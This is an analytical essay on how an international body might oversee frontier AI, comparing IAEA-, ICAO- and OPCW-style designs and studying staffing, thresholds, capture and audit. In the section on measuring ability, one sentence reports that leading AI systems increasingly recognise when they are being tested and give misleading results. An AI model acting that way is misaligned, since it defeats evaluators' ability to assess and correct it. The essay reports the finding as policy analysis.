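The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they analyse existing research and write one summary report a year, with shorter briefs when they see fit. Their reports may inform policy but cannot prescribe it. They present the annual report to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and give updates on their work up to twice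 a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It described the institutions that could assess them independently as "embryonic". The panel cannot fill this gap because its mandate is to review research, not to test models. With so few powers, it has little room to drift from its founders' control, though its members still decide which topics deserve a brief and which findings to stress. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

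Some governments test models through national AI safety institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of these institutes. The British and American institutes planned to exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. But the network is a form of cooperation between governments, and each institute's access to a company's systems depends on its own country's laws or on the company's consent.

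The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. These steps may help the two governments in a crisis, but they delegate no power to a third party.

No treaty body with worldwide membership can require a developer to open its systems. The closest equivalent is the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, request access to them and fine companies that refuse. Its enforcement powers over these models date from August 2026. It has power over foreign developers only as long as they want to sell in Europe. Kleine's finding that governments compete for influence through staff comes from a study of the Commission itself.

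### The calls of autumn 2026

The Norwegian–Finnish call began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their proposal for a new institution is more tentative, since they ask UN members only to explore it.

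Even the institution's basic function is unclear. According to the Hindustan Times, it could set standards and "enable verification". cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* says the same body would set binding standards and carry out checks itself. Governments could therefore support the proposal with different institutions in mind. A body that only enables verification might publish test methods and leave the testing to national institutes, whereas one that carries out checks needs inspectors and a right of entry.

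On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

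Guterres told the Security Council the next day that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that AI companies must be held accountable. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, saying that people trust those technologies because their makers are held accountable, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The three industries have quite different systems of control. National regulators license medicines. National regulators also inspect airlines, but an international body audits the aviation regulators' work. International inspectors routinely visit facilities only in the nuclear industry. A government that agreed with the comparison would still have to decide which of these systems to copy.

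It is also unclear whether the oversight would be independent of companies, member states, or both. A body independent of the companies could still take close instructions from its members. If it is also to be independent of the members, its founders are accepting from the start that it will sometimes act against their wishes. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit this question and the deadline.

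The Bridgetown summit also asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI in poorer countries. Participants suggested regional pools of processors to give each country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This resembles the bargain at the IAEA, where many members belong for the technical assistance and accept inspection in return.

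### Who has not signed

The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the September list. France then launched a separate declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Leaders of six countries and ten companies initially supported it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. Two weeks later, President Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

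The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch. The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron has argued for barring companies from selling in a market until they accept the principles. Britain has instead offered its institute's expertise and plans to raise AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. At the same meeting, Japan's prime minister supported technical cooperation but said that states could monitor models in different ways.

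The Norwegian–Finnish document does not explain why the United States or China was absent, as the Arabic-language outlet Elbalad News (2026) pointed out. The United States explained its general position when it objected to the UN's scientific panel. According to the Inquirer, its representative, Lovelace, said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members without enough transparency, and Guterres answered that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. China's absence is harder to explain because the signatories want the institution inside the UN framework, and according to Liu, China accepts AI governance only through the UN.

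### An agency for AI and a body that certifies countries

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would develop in five stages:

1. National institutes test the next generation of models, which gives governments evidence about how serious the risks are.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data, and some specialise in particular tests.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to agree on thresholds and on what companies must do when a model crosses them.
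4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, first by comparing companies' publications with their promises and with independent findings, and then by trying out remote checks.
5. Auditors visit large data centres, partly to confirm that nobody has tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

Like the IAEA, the agency would promote the technology as well as police it. It would also have a strong means of enforcement, because under a separate agreement on chips, only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced processors. The stages are meant to let trust and technical methods develop together, but they also resemble functional spillover. Once institutes share data, they have a reason to agree on methods, and once they agree on methods, each wants to know whether the others apply them. Belfield writes that the existing structures will generate their own pressure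 to close loopholes. Haas made much the same prediction about the European Coal and Steel Community, and it proved mostly wrong.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation, which would certify countries. National regulators would supervise companies, and the organisation would check the regulators. They modelled it on the aviation body ICAO, the shipping body IMO, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. Belfield thinks this differs from his own plan in degree, since an agency could do some of both. A French government commission has suggested a third institution, a World AI Organisation that would define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

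These plans mainly describe what a body would do, but the clauses on its offices and funding matter most for drift. Negotiators would probably copy many of these clauses from existing treaties. The table shows the clauses a new body would have if negotiators copied from the IAEA or ICAO.

| Question | Agency modelled on the IAEA | Certification body modelled on ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The board, with the general conference's approval | The council |
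| Who hires staff | The head, under the board's regulations | The head, with members taking part in professional appointments |
| Who pays | All members, plus voluntary contributions for assistance | All members |
| Who may inspect | The agency's own inspectors | National regulators inspect companies, and the body audits the regulators |
| Who can change technical standards | The secretariat for working figures, the members for new powers | Two-thirds of the council, unless a majority of all members object |
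| How it ends | No end date, though members may withdraw | No end date, though members may withdraw with a year's notice |

Neither model has an expiry date. The Coal and Steel Community did, and governments gave it extraordinary powers in the steel crisis of the early 1980s partly because they knew those powers would lapse. An AI body with a fixed term of ten or fifteen years might therefore receive stronger powers at the start. But in the last few years, a company could delay an inspection until the treaty expired.

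### The four conditions linked to slack

The table below scores the two designs on the four conditions that Heldt and colleagues linked to slack, using their scale of 0 to 1. The scores are rough judgements, because no such body exists and neither design settles the staffing clause.

| Design | Staffing rules favour the secretariat | Outside access | Dispersed authority | Vague mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
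| Agency with career staff | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Agency with staff on loan from national institutes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Certification body with career staff | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Certification body with staff chosen by members | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agency scores 0.7 on outside access because it would depend on companies, national institutes and private auditors for information. It would have three tasks (setting standards, monitoring, and sharing benefits), which probably means three departments with their own outlooks. Its mandate would grow in stages, so staff would have to interpret it repeatedly. A certification body, by contrast, would deal mostly with governments and have one main task.

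An agency with career staff scores 0.7 on both of the combinations that Heldt and colleagues associated with slack, because the lowest score in a combination counts. If national institutes lend the staff, the score falls to 0.3 with nothing else changed. The certification body scores 0.3 with either kind of staff, but this is little reassurance, because one of its two models, the IMO, showed slack in the same study. The IMO's secretariat controlled its own staffing. The other model, ICAO, showed no slack.

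Staffing the body with inspectors on loan from governments would probably reduce slack but increase the risk of capture. Few governments have people who can test the most capable models, so a handful of countries would supply most of the inspectors. UNSCOM relied on lent experts in Iraq, and one of the lending countries used UNSCOM's work to spy.

The institution in the September call would score close to 1 for vagueness, since governments have not yet agreed what it would verify or who would do the verifying. Such vagueness is normal in a first political statement, but it would become a problem if a treaty kept the same wording, perhaps because negotiators could not agree on anything more exact.

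### Thresholds that have to keep changing

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, a figure that can stay the same for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. AI thresholds would need frequent revision. Belfield reports that regulators in several countries chose a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) during training, above which developers face extra scrutiny.

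He expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it affects only a few systems. By his figures, GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ is possible by 2030. To keep pace with that 10,000-fold increase over seven years, the threshold would have to rise nearly fourfold every year. If it stayed at 10²⁶, it would cover runs 2,000 times smaller than the largest in 2030. If members revised it every two years, the largest runs would grow about fourteenfold between revisions.

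There is also a case for lowering the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous skill halved every year, a skill that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years. That is far below a fixed threshold and further still below a rising one. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger should therefore fall, even though one meant to catch the largest models should rise.

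The choice between these aims is political, but it could easily look like a technical adjustment. Moving the threshold can bring many more companies under inspection or release most of them. If the secretariat can move it alone, it can change its own mandate without a treaty amendment, but if every change needs the members' consent, the threshold may soon be obsolete. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, even though the treaty provides a simplified procedure for doing so.

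Under a compromise based on ICAO's rule, the staff or the council could change a figure quickly, and the change would stand unless a majority of members objected within a few months. In the delegation models, however, a proposal that takes effect by default favours whoever drafts it, especially when members disagree. The treaty could limit that advantage by setting a range for the figure, which would work like the cap in the model of a biased staff.

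### Measuring ability instead of material

Computing power is at least measurable. Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and many steps in the supply chain depend on only one to three companies. According to Belfield, each item of nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors might therefore find AI easier to track than nuclear technology in this respect.

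But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. He concedes that regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, and says governments use computing power because developers often discover those abilities only after training or even release. His plans also assume that more computing power will continue to produce more capable models. He writes that the plans would be much less compelling if progress came mainly from better methods, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

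The September signatories want states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, so someone would have to measure capability itself. Suppose states agree to meet when a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. One team of testers gives the model a single attempt at each task and records a 35% success rate. Another gives it ten attempts and better software tools, and records 60%. Only the second result would oblige states to meet, even though both teams reported honestly.

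A nuclear inspector also makes choices when sampling material, but two laboratories that weigh the same sample should agree. Here the result depends on how hard the testers try, and there is no natural stopping point. Inspectors who favour strict rules could keep looking until they found a way across the threshold, which would be slippage. Those who were short of time, or wanted to avoid a quarrel with a powerful member, could stop early, which would be shirking. It would be very hard to tell the two apart from the results.

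Members could reduce the inspectors' freedom by writing the test procedure into the rules. But developers can prepare their models for a fixed test, and better ways of using a model soon make the test out of date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reports that leading systems are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested and to produce misleading results, a problem with no counterpart in a chemical plant. Inspectors who suspect this would have to use their own judgement to decide whether to report the measured score or a higher one that they believe to be true.

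### Inspectors who come from the companies

A small number of companies employ many of the people who understand the most capable models. Belfield thinks regulation could concentrate on the five to ten largest developers, which would make inspection manageable but mean that recruits come from very few places. The UN already depends on such people to some extent. When the scientific panel issued its first brief in September 2026, Guterres invited experts from the leading AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to its work, according to Elbalad News.

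If an AI body limited contracts to seven years, as the IAEA and the OPCW do, its inspectors would return to a job market where the main employers were the companies they had inspected. An inspector might go easy on a likely future employer even without any offer or promise. Longer contracts would weaken that temptation but also let staff develop a common outlook and lose touch with a field that changes every few months.

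Treaties could require inspectors to wait before joining a company. Few specialists would accept this without generous pay while they wait, and governments that object to high UN salaries would have to provide it. The body could also recruit from universities and national institutes, though their staff may lack recent experience with the largest models.

### Two dominant states

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to estimates cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Companies in the two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An inspectorate with access to every country except these two could examine at most a tenth of this computing power.

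The IAEA's most powerful members are nuclear-weapon states, which face few inspections themselves and want reliable information about others. In an AI body, the most powerful members would be the main subjects of inspection. Malis and colleagues predict that a lead state would leave a body with very good experts, and this is more likely if those experts would be inspecting the state's own companies from the first day.

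If the two governments disagreed, the secretariat would have more freedom in work that needs neither government's cooperation, such as drafting standards and publishing assessments, and the AI body might drift from its founders' control in that work. The secretariat would not gain the same freedom over inspections, because either government could refuse access. If the two governments agreed, they could jointly capture the body and shape its rules to suit their own companies, and the other members would have little to bargain with.

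### Findings that members cannot check

The files that make up a trained model are easy to copy, and anyone who steals them can use the model without repeating the training. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security against such theft. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met the third level, which would probably stop criminal groups and insiders but not capable states. Inspectors with broad access would give thieves another possible route to the files. Inspectors would also learn about weaknesses in widely used models, so their offices would become a target for spies.

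Remote monitoring reduces this danger. Under one proposal he describes, an auditor sends a mathematical problem to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The method could help uncover a secret training run, but it could not show whether a declared model is dangerous, because that would require testing the model itself.

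Companies would presumably insist that such tests take place on their premises and that the details stay confidential. The OPCW has similar rules, but it can send samples to at least two laboratories, and members know that the laboratories must agree. If only one team of AI inspectors saw a model, members would have to take the team's report on trust. As in the delegation models, they would discount the report's finer points as possible exaggeration, so even an accurate inspectorate would be of little use to them. Letting a second team repeat the tests on the premises would help, though the company would have to trust twice as many people.

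### Too strong or too weak

Some critics fear that such an institution would have too much power, or that the wrong governments would control it. The American objection to the scientific panel is one example. It seems exaggerated for a panel that cannot prescribe anything. It is a stronger objection to a body with inspectors, because a conference in which each state has one vote could overrule the country with the largest AI industry. The OPCW's members overruled Russia in this way in 2018, when they gave the secretariat the power to assign blame for attacks. Governments that approved of that vote might object if a similar majority voted for intrusive inspections of their own companies.

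If the chip agreement in Belfield's plan let only compliant countries import advanced processors, an adverse finding could shut a country out of much of the AI industry. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can impose a comparable penalty by itself. Governments would put great pressure on the staff who made such findings, and a small bias in the staff's methods would have serious effects. Poorer countries have particular reason to worry because they depend on imported chips and could not repeat the tests. According to Xinhua, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

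Others expect the institution to be too weak or too late. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks governments are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch.

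Belfield tries to answer three further objections to the comparison with the IAEA. The first is that the main states do not agree on the danger. He replies that testing models will supply evidence about it, which assumes that governments will agree once they see the evidence. The dispute over Douma showed that governments can look at the same technical findings and still believe whichever experts support their side. The second objection is that software is too intangible to inspect. He replies that training depends on very visible machinery, which is a good answer for training but works less well for a finished model, because a company can copy it and run it elsewhere. The third is that the IAEA itself has failed, and he replies that most assessments consider it successful.

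Weakness seems the more likely failure at first. A secretariat cannot expand its inspections if the two governments that matter most have not agreed to any, and the companies' commitments in Paris carry no penalty. But a weak body could still be captured. If it has no right of access and little money, it must rely on whichever governments and companies choose to help it, and they can decide what its staff see. A company that volunteers its models for testing could withdraw them after an unwelcome report. Inspectors with no other access to models would know this, and it could influence what they write.

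## What auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers have found

To find out whether an AI inspectorate was softening its reports to keep a company's cooperation, its member governments could send auditors to examine its work routinely, or wait for someone to complain and then investigate. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls the first method police-patrol oversight and the second fire-alarm oversight. The paper is about the US Congress and the agencies under it, so its argument needs some adjustment for a body that belongs to many governments and works largely in secret.

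### Patrols and alarms

On patrol, legislators look for problems themselves. They read an agency's documents, commission scientific studies, observe its work in the field and hold hearings, according to a lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare. This is expensive, and most of what they examine is probably in order. With a fire alarm, they enable citizens and interest groups to watch the agency and complain, so other people do most of the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress had mostly chosen alarms over patrols, while critics concluded that it neglected oversight because they saw few patrols.

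A whistleblower can report a problem within days of the harm, whereas auditors and evaluators work to their own schedule. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) first reviewed the IAEA's management in 2012, 55 years after the agency began work.

Suppose an auditor draws 20 of an inspectorate's 400 files each year. If staff have altered one file, the auditor has a 5% chance of drawing it. If they have altered 40, the chance of drawing at least one is about 88%. Patrols are therefore better at catching drift, which persists, than a single act of slack. But an auditor who draws an altered file may lack the technical training to recognise it. Alarms need no sample, but they depend on a victim who notices the harm, knows its cause and expects somebody to listen.

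Political scientists disagree about whether such oversight is enough, as Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe in *Learning from Oversight*. Some scholars assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, and conclude that delegation amounts to abdication. Others point to how much oversight legislators carry out, and assume that it is enough.

International bodies are also harder to oversee because many members share the benefits of oversight. If a thorough audit cost €4 million and saved each of forty members €300,000, they would save €12 million in total, but no member would pay for it alone. A lead state with much more at stake might pay, but its auditors would then ask the questions that interest that state.

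### Why alarms work poorly at an inspectorate

Those harmed by a domestic agency are mostly firms and citizens, who can complain in public, whereas an international inspectorate affects governments and its work is confidential. Most member states never see the file on another state, so they have little basis for complaint. Staff see the files, but at the OPCW their secrecy agreements bind them for five years after they leave.

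An inspected government usually knows whether the inspectors treated it fairly, but it has reasons to protest either way. Suppose other members think there is a 10% chance that the inspectors are biased. If an accused state protests 90% of the time when they are biased and 80% of the time when they are fair, its protest should raise that estimate only to about 11%. Errors in a state's favour go unreported, because the state keeps quiet and the neighbours it endangers do not know about them.

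The dispute over the IAEA's state-level concept shows when member states can raise an effective alarm. In 2012 Russia, Argentina and Brazil could object to a general method of planning inspections without seeing the confidential file on any country, and their different interests made the complaint more credible. They could not have objected to a bias that appeared only in the confidential reports on one country, because they would not have seen it.

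### Who appoints the overseers and what they see

| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it may see | To whom it reports | What members do with the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor | The conference of members, which usually picks a national audit office | Accounts and management records | The conference | The IAEA had not followed a recommendation of 2002 ten years later |
| Internal oversight office | The director-general | Most of the secretariat's files | The director-general | The IAEA's members have received yearly results since 2012 |
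| Joint Inspection Unit | The UN General Assembly | Any relevant document, under its statute | The body's head and its members | In 2012 the IAEA's Board received the reports but did not discuss them |
| IMF's Independent Evaluation Office | The Fund's Executive Board | Most internal documents | The Executive Board | The Board discusses the evaluations |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The US president, with the Senate's consent | US files, and what the body agrees to share | The US Congress | The State Department takes up recommendations with other members |
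| Staff who complain | Nobody | Their own work | An ethics or oversight office, and sometimes a tribunal | Members may learn of a complaint only from a leak |

International bodies carry out a modest share of inspectors' recommendations even when they cooperate well. Between 2004 and 2010 the IAEA accepted 61.9% of the recommendations made by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU). It had carried out 50.3% of those by the end of 2010, or about 31% of all the recommendations. *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012) rated this quite high compared with other organisations.

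### What reviewers found at the IAEA

Zhang and Inomata interviewed the Director General and five of his six deputies, and surveyed the staff, of whom 37.2% replied. They also approached 22 member states, and the few that were available thought the agency was well run. Of the staff who replied, only 27% said that managers met the standards of accountability that went with their authority, while 37% answered "somewhat" and 22% said no.

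The inspectors made ten recommendations. They wanted a two-term limit for the Director General, job descriptions and annual performance agreements for the most senior managers, a fundraising strategy, a plan to carry out the gender policy, clearer rules for granting long-term appointments, and enough money for training. They also asked the agency to consider a separate ethics office, the Board to discuss JIU reports, and the members to elect an independent audit committee.

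GAO, which audits for Congress, has reviewed the IAEA repeatedly. Its *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993) said the IAEA could not ensure that states were complying with safeguards because its authority to inspect was limited. The Additional Protocol later addressed part of that problem. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) credited the agency with stronger safeguards but found weaknesses. According to the IAEA, the auditors wanted fewer agreements that restricted inspectors' authority, better measures of effectiveness, and changes to the personnel practices that made it hard to recruit and keep critical staff.

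The United States pays about a quarter of the budget for the IAEA's technical assistance programme, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). From 1997 through 2007 the programme gave more than $55 million to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States had designated as state sponsors of terrorism. Neither the State Department nor the IAEA systematically tried to limit this aid, according to an extract in Iran Watch's *Report on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), GAO stood by its recommendations.

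The auditors measured this aid against US sanctions policy, which does not bind the agency. The Board approves the assistance programme, and the Statute forbids political conditions that conflict with its own terms. American critics could easily call the aid a departure from the agency's purpose, but the secretariat was doing what the members had jointly agreed, although the agency's largest contributor disliked the result.

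GAO's auditors interviewed 15 experts and officials from 16 countries, including Brazil and Russia, for *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2013). They found that the IAEA had not clearly defined the state-level concept or explained how it would apply it. Several countries feared that inspectors would use the concept subjectively, discriminate between states or intrude too far into civilian plants. The agency had also not worked out what the change would cost.

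The auditors criticised the nuclear security programme for relying on voluntary money that varied from year to year, not assessing its needs beyond a two-year budget, and not systematically reporting how well it performed. The agency also had no long-term plan for running and financing a planned reserve of reactor fuel, which some foreign officials called "a solution looking for a problem".

In 2011, the security programme received $5.3 million from the regular budget and $25 million in voluntary cash, so donors supplied about 83% of its money. The United States alone gave $13.4 million, or 44% of the total. GAO treated this dependence as an obstacle to planning, but it also gives one member a great deal of influence over the programme. Safeguards were less exposed to this influence, since voluntary cash supplied only about 19% of their funds.

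In 2005 GAO asked for better measures of the security programme's results, and in 2013 it again criticised how the agency reported its performance. HSToday reported that in 2019 GAO was still asking the agency to set baselines and measurable targets and to include the results consistently in its reports to members. GAO's other recommendations that year concerned guidelines for setting priorities, steadier funding and better coordination. A programme that doesn't measure its results in this way could drift from what its members want without anyone being able to prove it.

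GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) identified tight budgets, the growth of nuclear power and new types of reactor as the main pressures on safeguards. The IAEA's regular budget was about $418 million in 2022. The United States paid $105 million of it, and about $161 million went to safeguards. New tasks also draw staff away from old ones. According to preliminary findings in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required about $10 million a year above the existing safeguards budget for 15 years, and the agency planned to move 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions.

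### How many findings concern the mandate

The table sorts the JIU's ten recommendations and sixteen GAO findings and recommendations. "Mismanagement" covers any weakness in how the agency runs itself, even if nobody acted improperly, and "underperformance" means the agency did its agreed work less well than the reviewers expected.

| Review | Mismanagement | Underperformance | Departure from mandate |
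|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Inspection Unit, 2012 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GAO, 1993 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GAO, 2005 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GAO, 2009 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GAO, 2013 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| GAO, 2019 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 4 | 1 |

Only one of the 26 concerns the mandate, and only on a generous reading. The auditors reported in 2013 that the state-level concept was poorly defined and that several governments were worried, but they did not conclude that the secretariat had exceeded its powers. They closed the related recommendations in August 2016, after deciding that the agency had defined the concept clearly. The categories are rough, and the same weakness in measuring results appears more than once.

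The low count is weak evidence that drift is rare, because hardly anyone had asked these reviewers to look for it. The JIU examined management and administration. GAO answered questions from Congress, and the US government supported the state-level concept. None of these reviews aimed to recheck the inspectors' technical judgements. The one finding about the mandate concerned the state-level concept, and governments had already raised concerns about that in 2012, before the auditors reported on it.

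The count covers only the IAEA. The OPCW does not take part in the JIU and depends more on its external auditor and its own oversight office. In April 2021 its Conference chose India's Comptroller and Auditor General as external auditor. An auditor can check complaints such as the American one about José Bustani's handling of money, but is poorly placed to judge the chemistry and engineering in the Douma dispute.

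### The IMF and the growth of its mandate

The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from the Fund's management, has examined the growth of the Fund's mandate. The Executive Board met on 10 June 2024 to discuss the office's evaluation, *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate*. Liu cites the evaluation in describing how far the Fund's work has spread. That work now covers governance, social spending and gender, and a trust supports countries facing climate and health challenges.

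Such work is hard to judge against the text of the mandate. According to an Australian Treasury paper that Liu quotes, "virtually every aspect of an economy can be said to be macro-economically relevant". A former senior leader of the Fund told Liu that the mandate had not changed, only its application and the range of subjects that staff considered critical to the economy. An auditor who compared the Fund's activities with its founding articles might therefore never find a breach, so an evaluator has to trace who proposed and approved each extension.

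The United States, the Fund's lead state, complained both before and after the evaluation. The US Treasury warned about climate work in 2023, and the United States had also resisted the Fund's plans to work on vaccines, according to one of Liu's interviewees. In April 2025, ten months after the Board's discussion, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the Fund's main tasks. The discussion had evidently not settled the matter for the United States, though a new administration with different aims had since taken office.

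These complaints do not prove drift. Liu attributes much of the expansion to the staff's initiative, but the Executive Board approved the trust in 2022, so members authorised at least that part. The United States has only about a sixth of the votes, and other members may have wanted the work it disliked. An evaluator can determine which steps the Board approved, but the Board then has to judge the results, even though some of the decisions under review were its own.

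### Staff who report wrongdoing

Inspectors can notice a distorted finding that an auditor would miss, but reporting it may end their careers. The UN Secretariat adopted a policy against retaliation in 2005, but two later cases suggest that such protection can be unreliable.

James Wasserstrom, who worked for the UN mission in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption in 2007. UN police then detained him and searched his home. The UN's ethics office found no retaliation. A UN tribunal disagreed in 2012 and later awarded him $65,000. An appeals tribunal reversed the outcome in 2014, ruling that judges could not review the ethics office's conclusion.

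In 2014 Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him in April 2015. The next month a tribunal ordered it to lift the suspension, and investigators cleared him in January 2016. He resigned later that year.

Two prominent cases cannot show how common retaliation is. Official counts of complaints would not show this either, because a low count may mean that little is wrong or that staff are afraid to speak.

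Inspectors who speak out are probably in a weaker position than most UN staff. They usually cannot prove that a finding is wrong without revealing confidential data, which is an offence, as the Douma dissenters discovered. Many also have short contracts. At the IAEA, an official who hopes to stay beyond the usual seven years needs managers' approval, which is a reason to keep quiet. This makes the JIU's request for clearer rules on long-term appointments more important than it looks.

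### Who watches the overseers

At the IAEA, the head of internal oversight reports to the Director General, who also approves the office's annual work plan. This arrangement is much better suited to investigating staff misconduct than to examining the Director General. Since 2012 the office has also reported yearly to a committee of the Board, though a review that year found that the office's charter did not yet guarantee this.

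An independent audit committee would examine the auditors' plans, budgets and effectiveness. The IAEA's external auditor first recommended one in 2002, and the Director General approved terms of reference in April 2003, but the agency still had no committee when Zhang and Inomata visited. By 2011, 16 of 21 UN organisations had one. The secretariat objected that committee members might disclose secrets about safeguards and nuclear security. Zhang and Inomata thought careful rules on membership and working methods could deal with this risk. The objection has some merit because each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a secretariat could use the same argument to avoid any scrutiny of its most sensitive work.

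Senior management also restricted the JIU's review. Before the interviews, it told managers in a message to keep to the questionnaire and to give additional information only if it already appeared in official documents. Zhang and Inomata questioned whether this met the agency's duty to cooperate. If managers followed the instructions strictly, the interviews could have revealed little that members did not already have in writing.

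The JIU is also small: it had 11 inspectors and produced 11 reports and one note in 2011, according to the UN Evaluation Group's profile *Joint Inspection Unit (Observer)*. The organisations it inspects share its costs (Joint Inspection Unit, 2013). No single organisation controls its funding, but together they have little reason to want a larger inspectorate.

GAO has more resources and does not depend on the IAEA for money, but it needs cooperation to see anything beyond American files. For the 2024 review it met officials from seven other members through the US Mission in Vienna. It asked the Mission for countries with diverse views, but those who agreed to meet American auditors may differ from those who did not.

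Andonova (2025) points out in *The scope of accountability of international organisations* that only members have formal authority to supervise an international body. She expects such bodies to be most accountable to members that can affect their funding, membership or senior appointments. More oversight can therefore increase the lead state's influence. In 2014 the US Congress made 15% of American contributions to UN agencies conditional on the agencies publishing audits and protecting whistleblowers. Most members could share those aims, but few could have enforced such a condition.

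### Regaining control

Heldt and colleagues describe how members have responded when they believed a body had let them down. In 1993 the JIU reported that the World Health Organization was falling short in its work on local health systems. Members froze the organization's regular budget, and major donors cut their funding.

A freeze of this kind can weaken the members' joint control. Voluntary contributions, often earmarked by the donor, later made up most of the WHO's funding. Staff who depend on such grants have to please individual donors, so a freeze meant to reduce slack can make capture easier.

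Leaving gives a state even less control. The United States cut off its funding to UNESCO and later withdrew, but Palestine remained a member. The United States rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again. Blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body was more effective, but it harmed the other members.

Researchers have learned more about how members react to slack than about whether their reactions work. Heldt and colleagues infer slack from members' reactions, so their scores cannot also show whether those reactions ended it.

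The IAEA's members tried a milder remedy with the state-level concept. They kept asking the secretariat for explanations until it put the concept's limits in writing, and they did not cut its budget or remove anyone. They could then check later practice against that text, but an outside auditor would need access to the confidential inspection plans to do the same.

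## Measurements that could detect drift in an AI body

From the start, members of an AI body would need a written record of what they want, like the text that set the limits of the state-level concept, because nobody can measure drift without one.

### A baseline that members keep up to date

Few international bodies have a usable record of this kind. The UN's mandates are spread across more than 40,000 resolutions since 1946, according to the United Nations' *UN80 Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*. Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reports that more than 85% of them contain no provision for review or termination. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the problem on 31 March 2026, according to IISD's *UNGA strengthens mandate creation, implementation and review*. The resolution, reproduced in Dodds's *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*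 (2026), asks the Secretary-General to keep a full registry of mandates up to date. It also commits members to writing mandates with defined scopes, review clauses and, where appropriate, clauses for retiring them.

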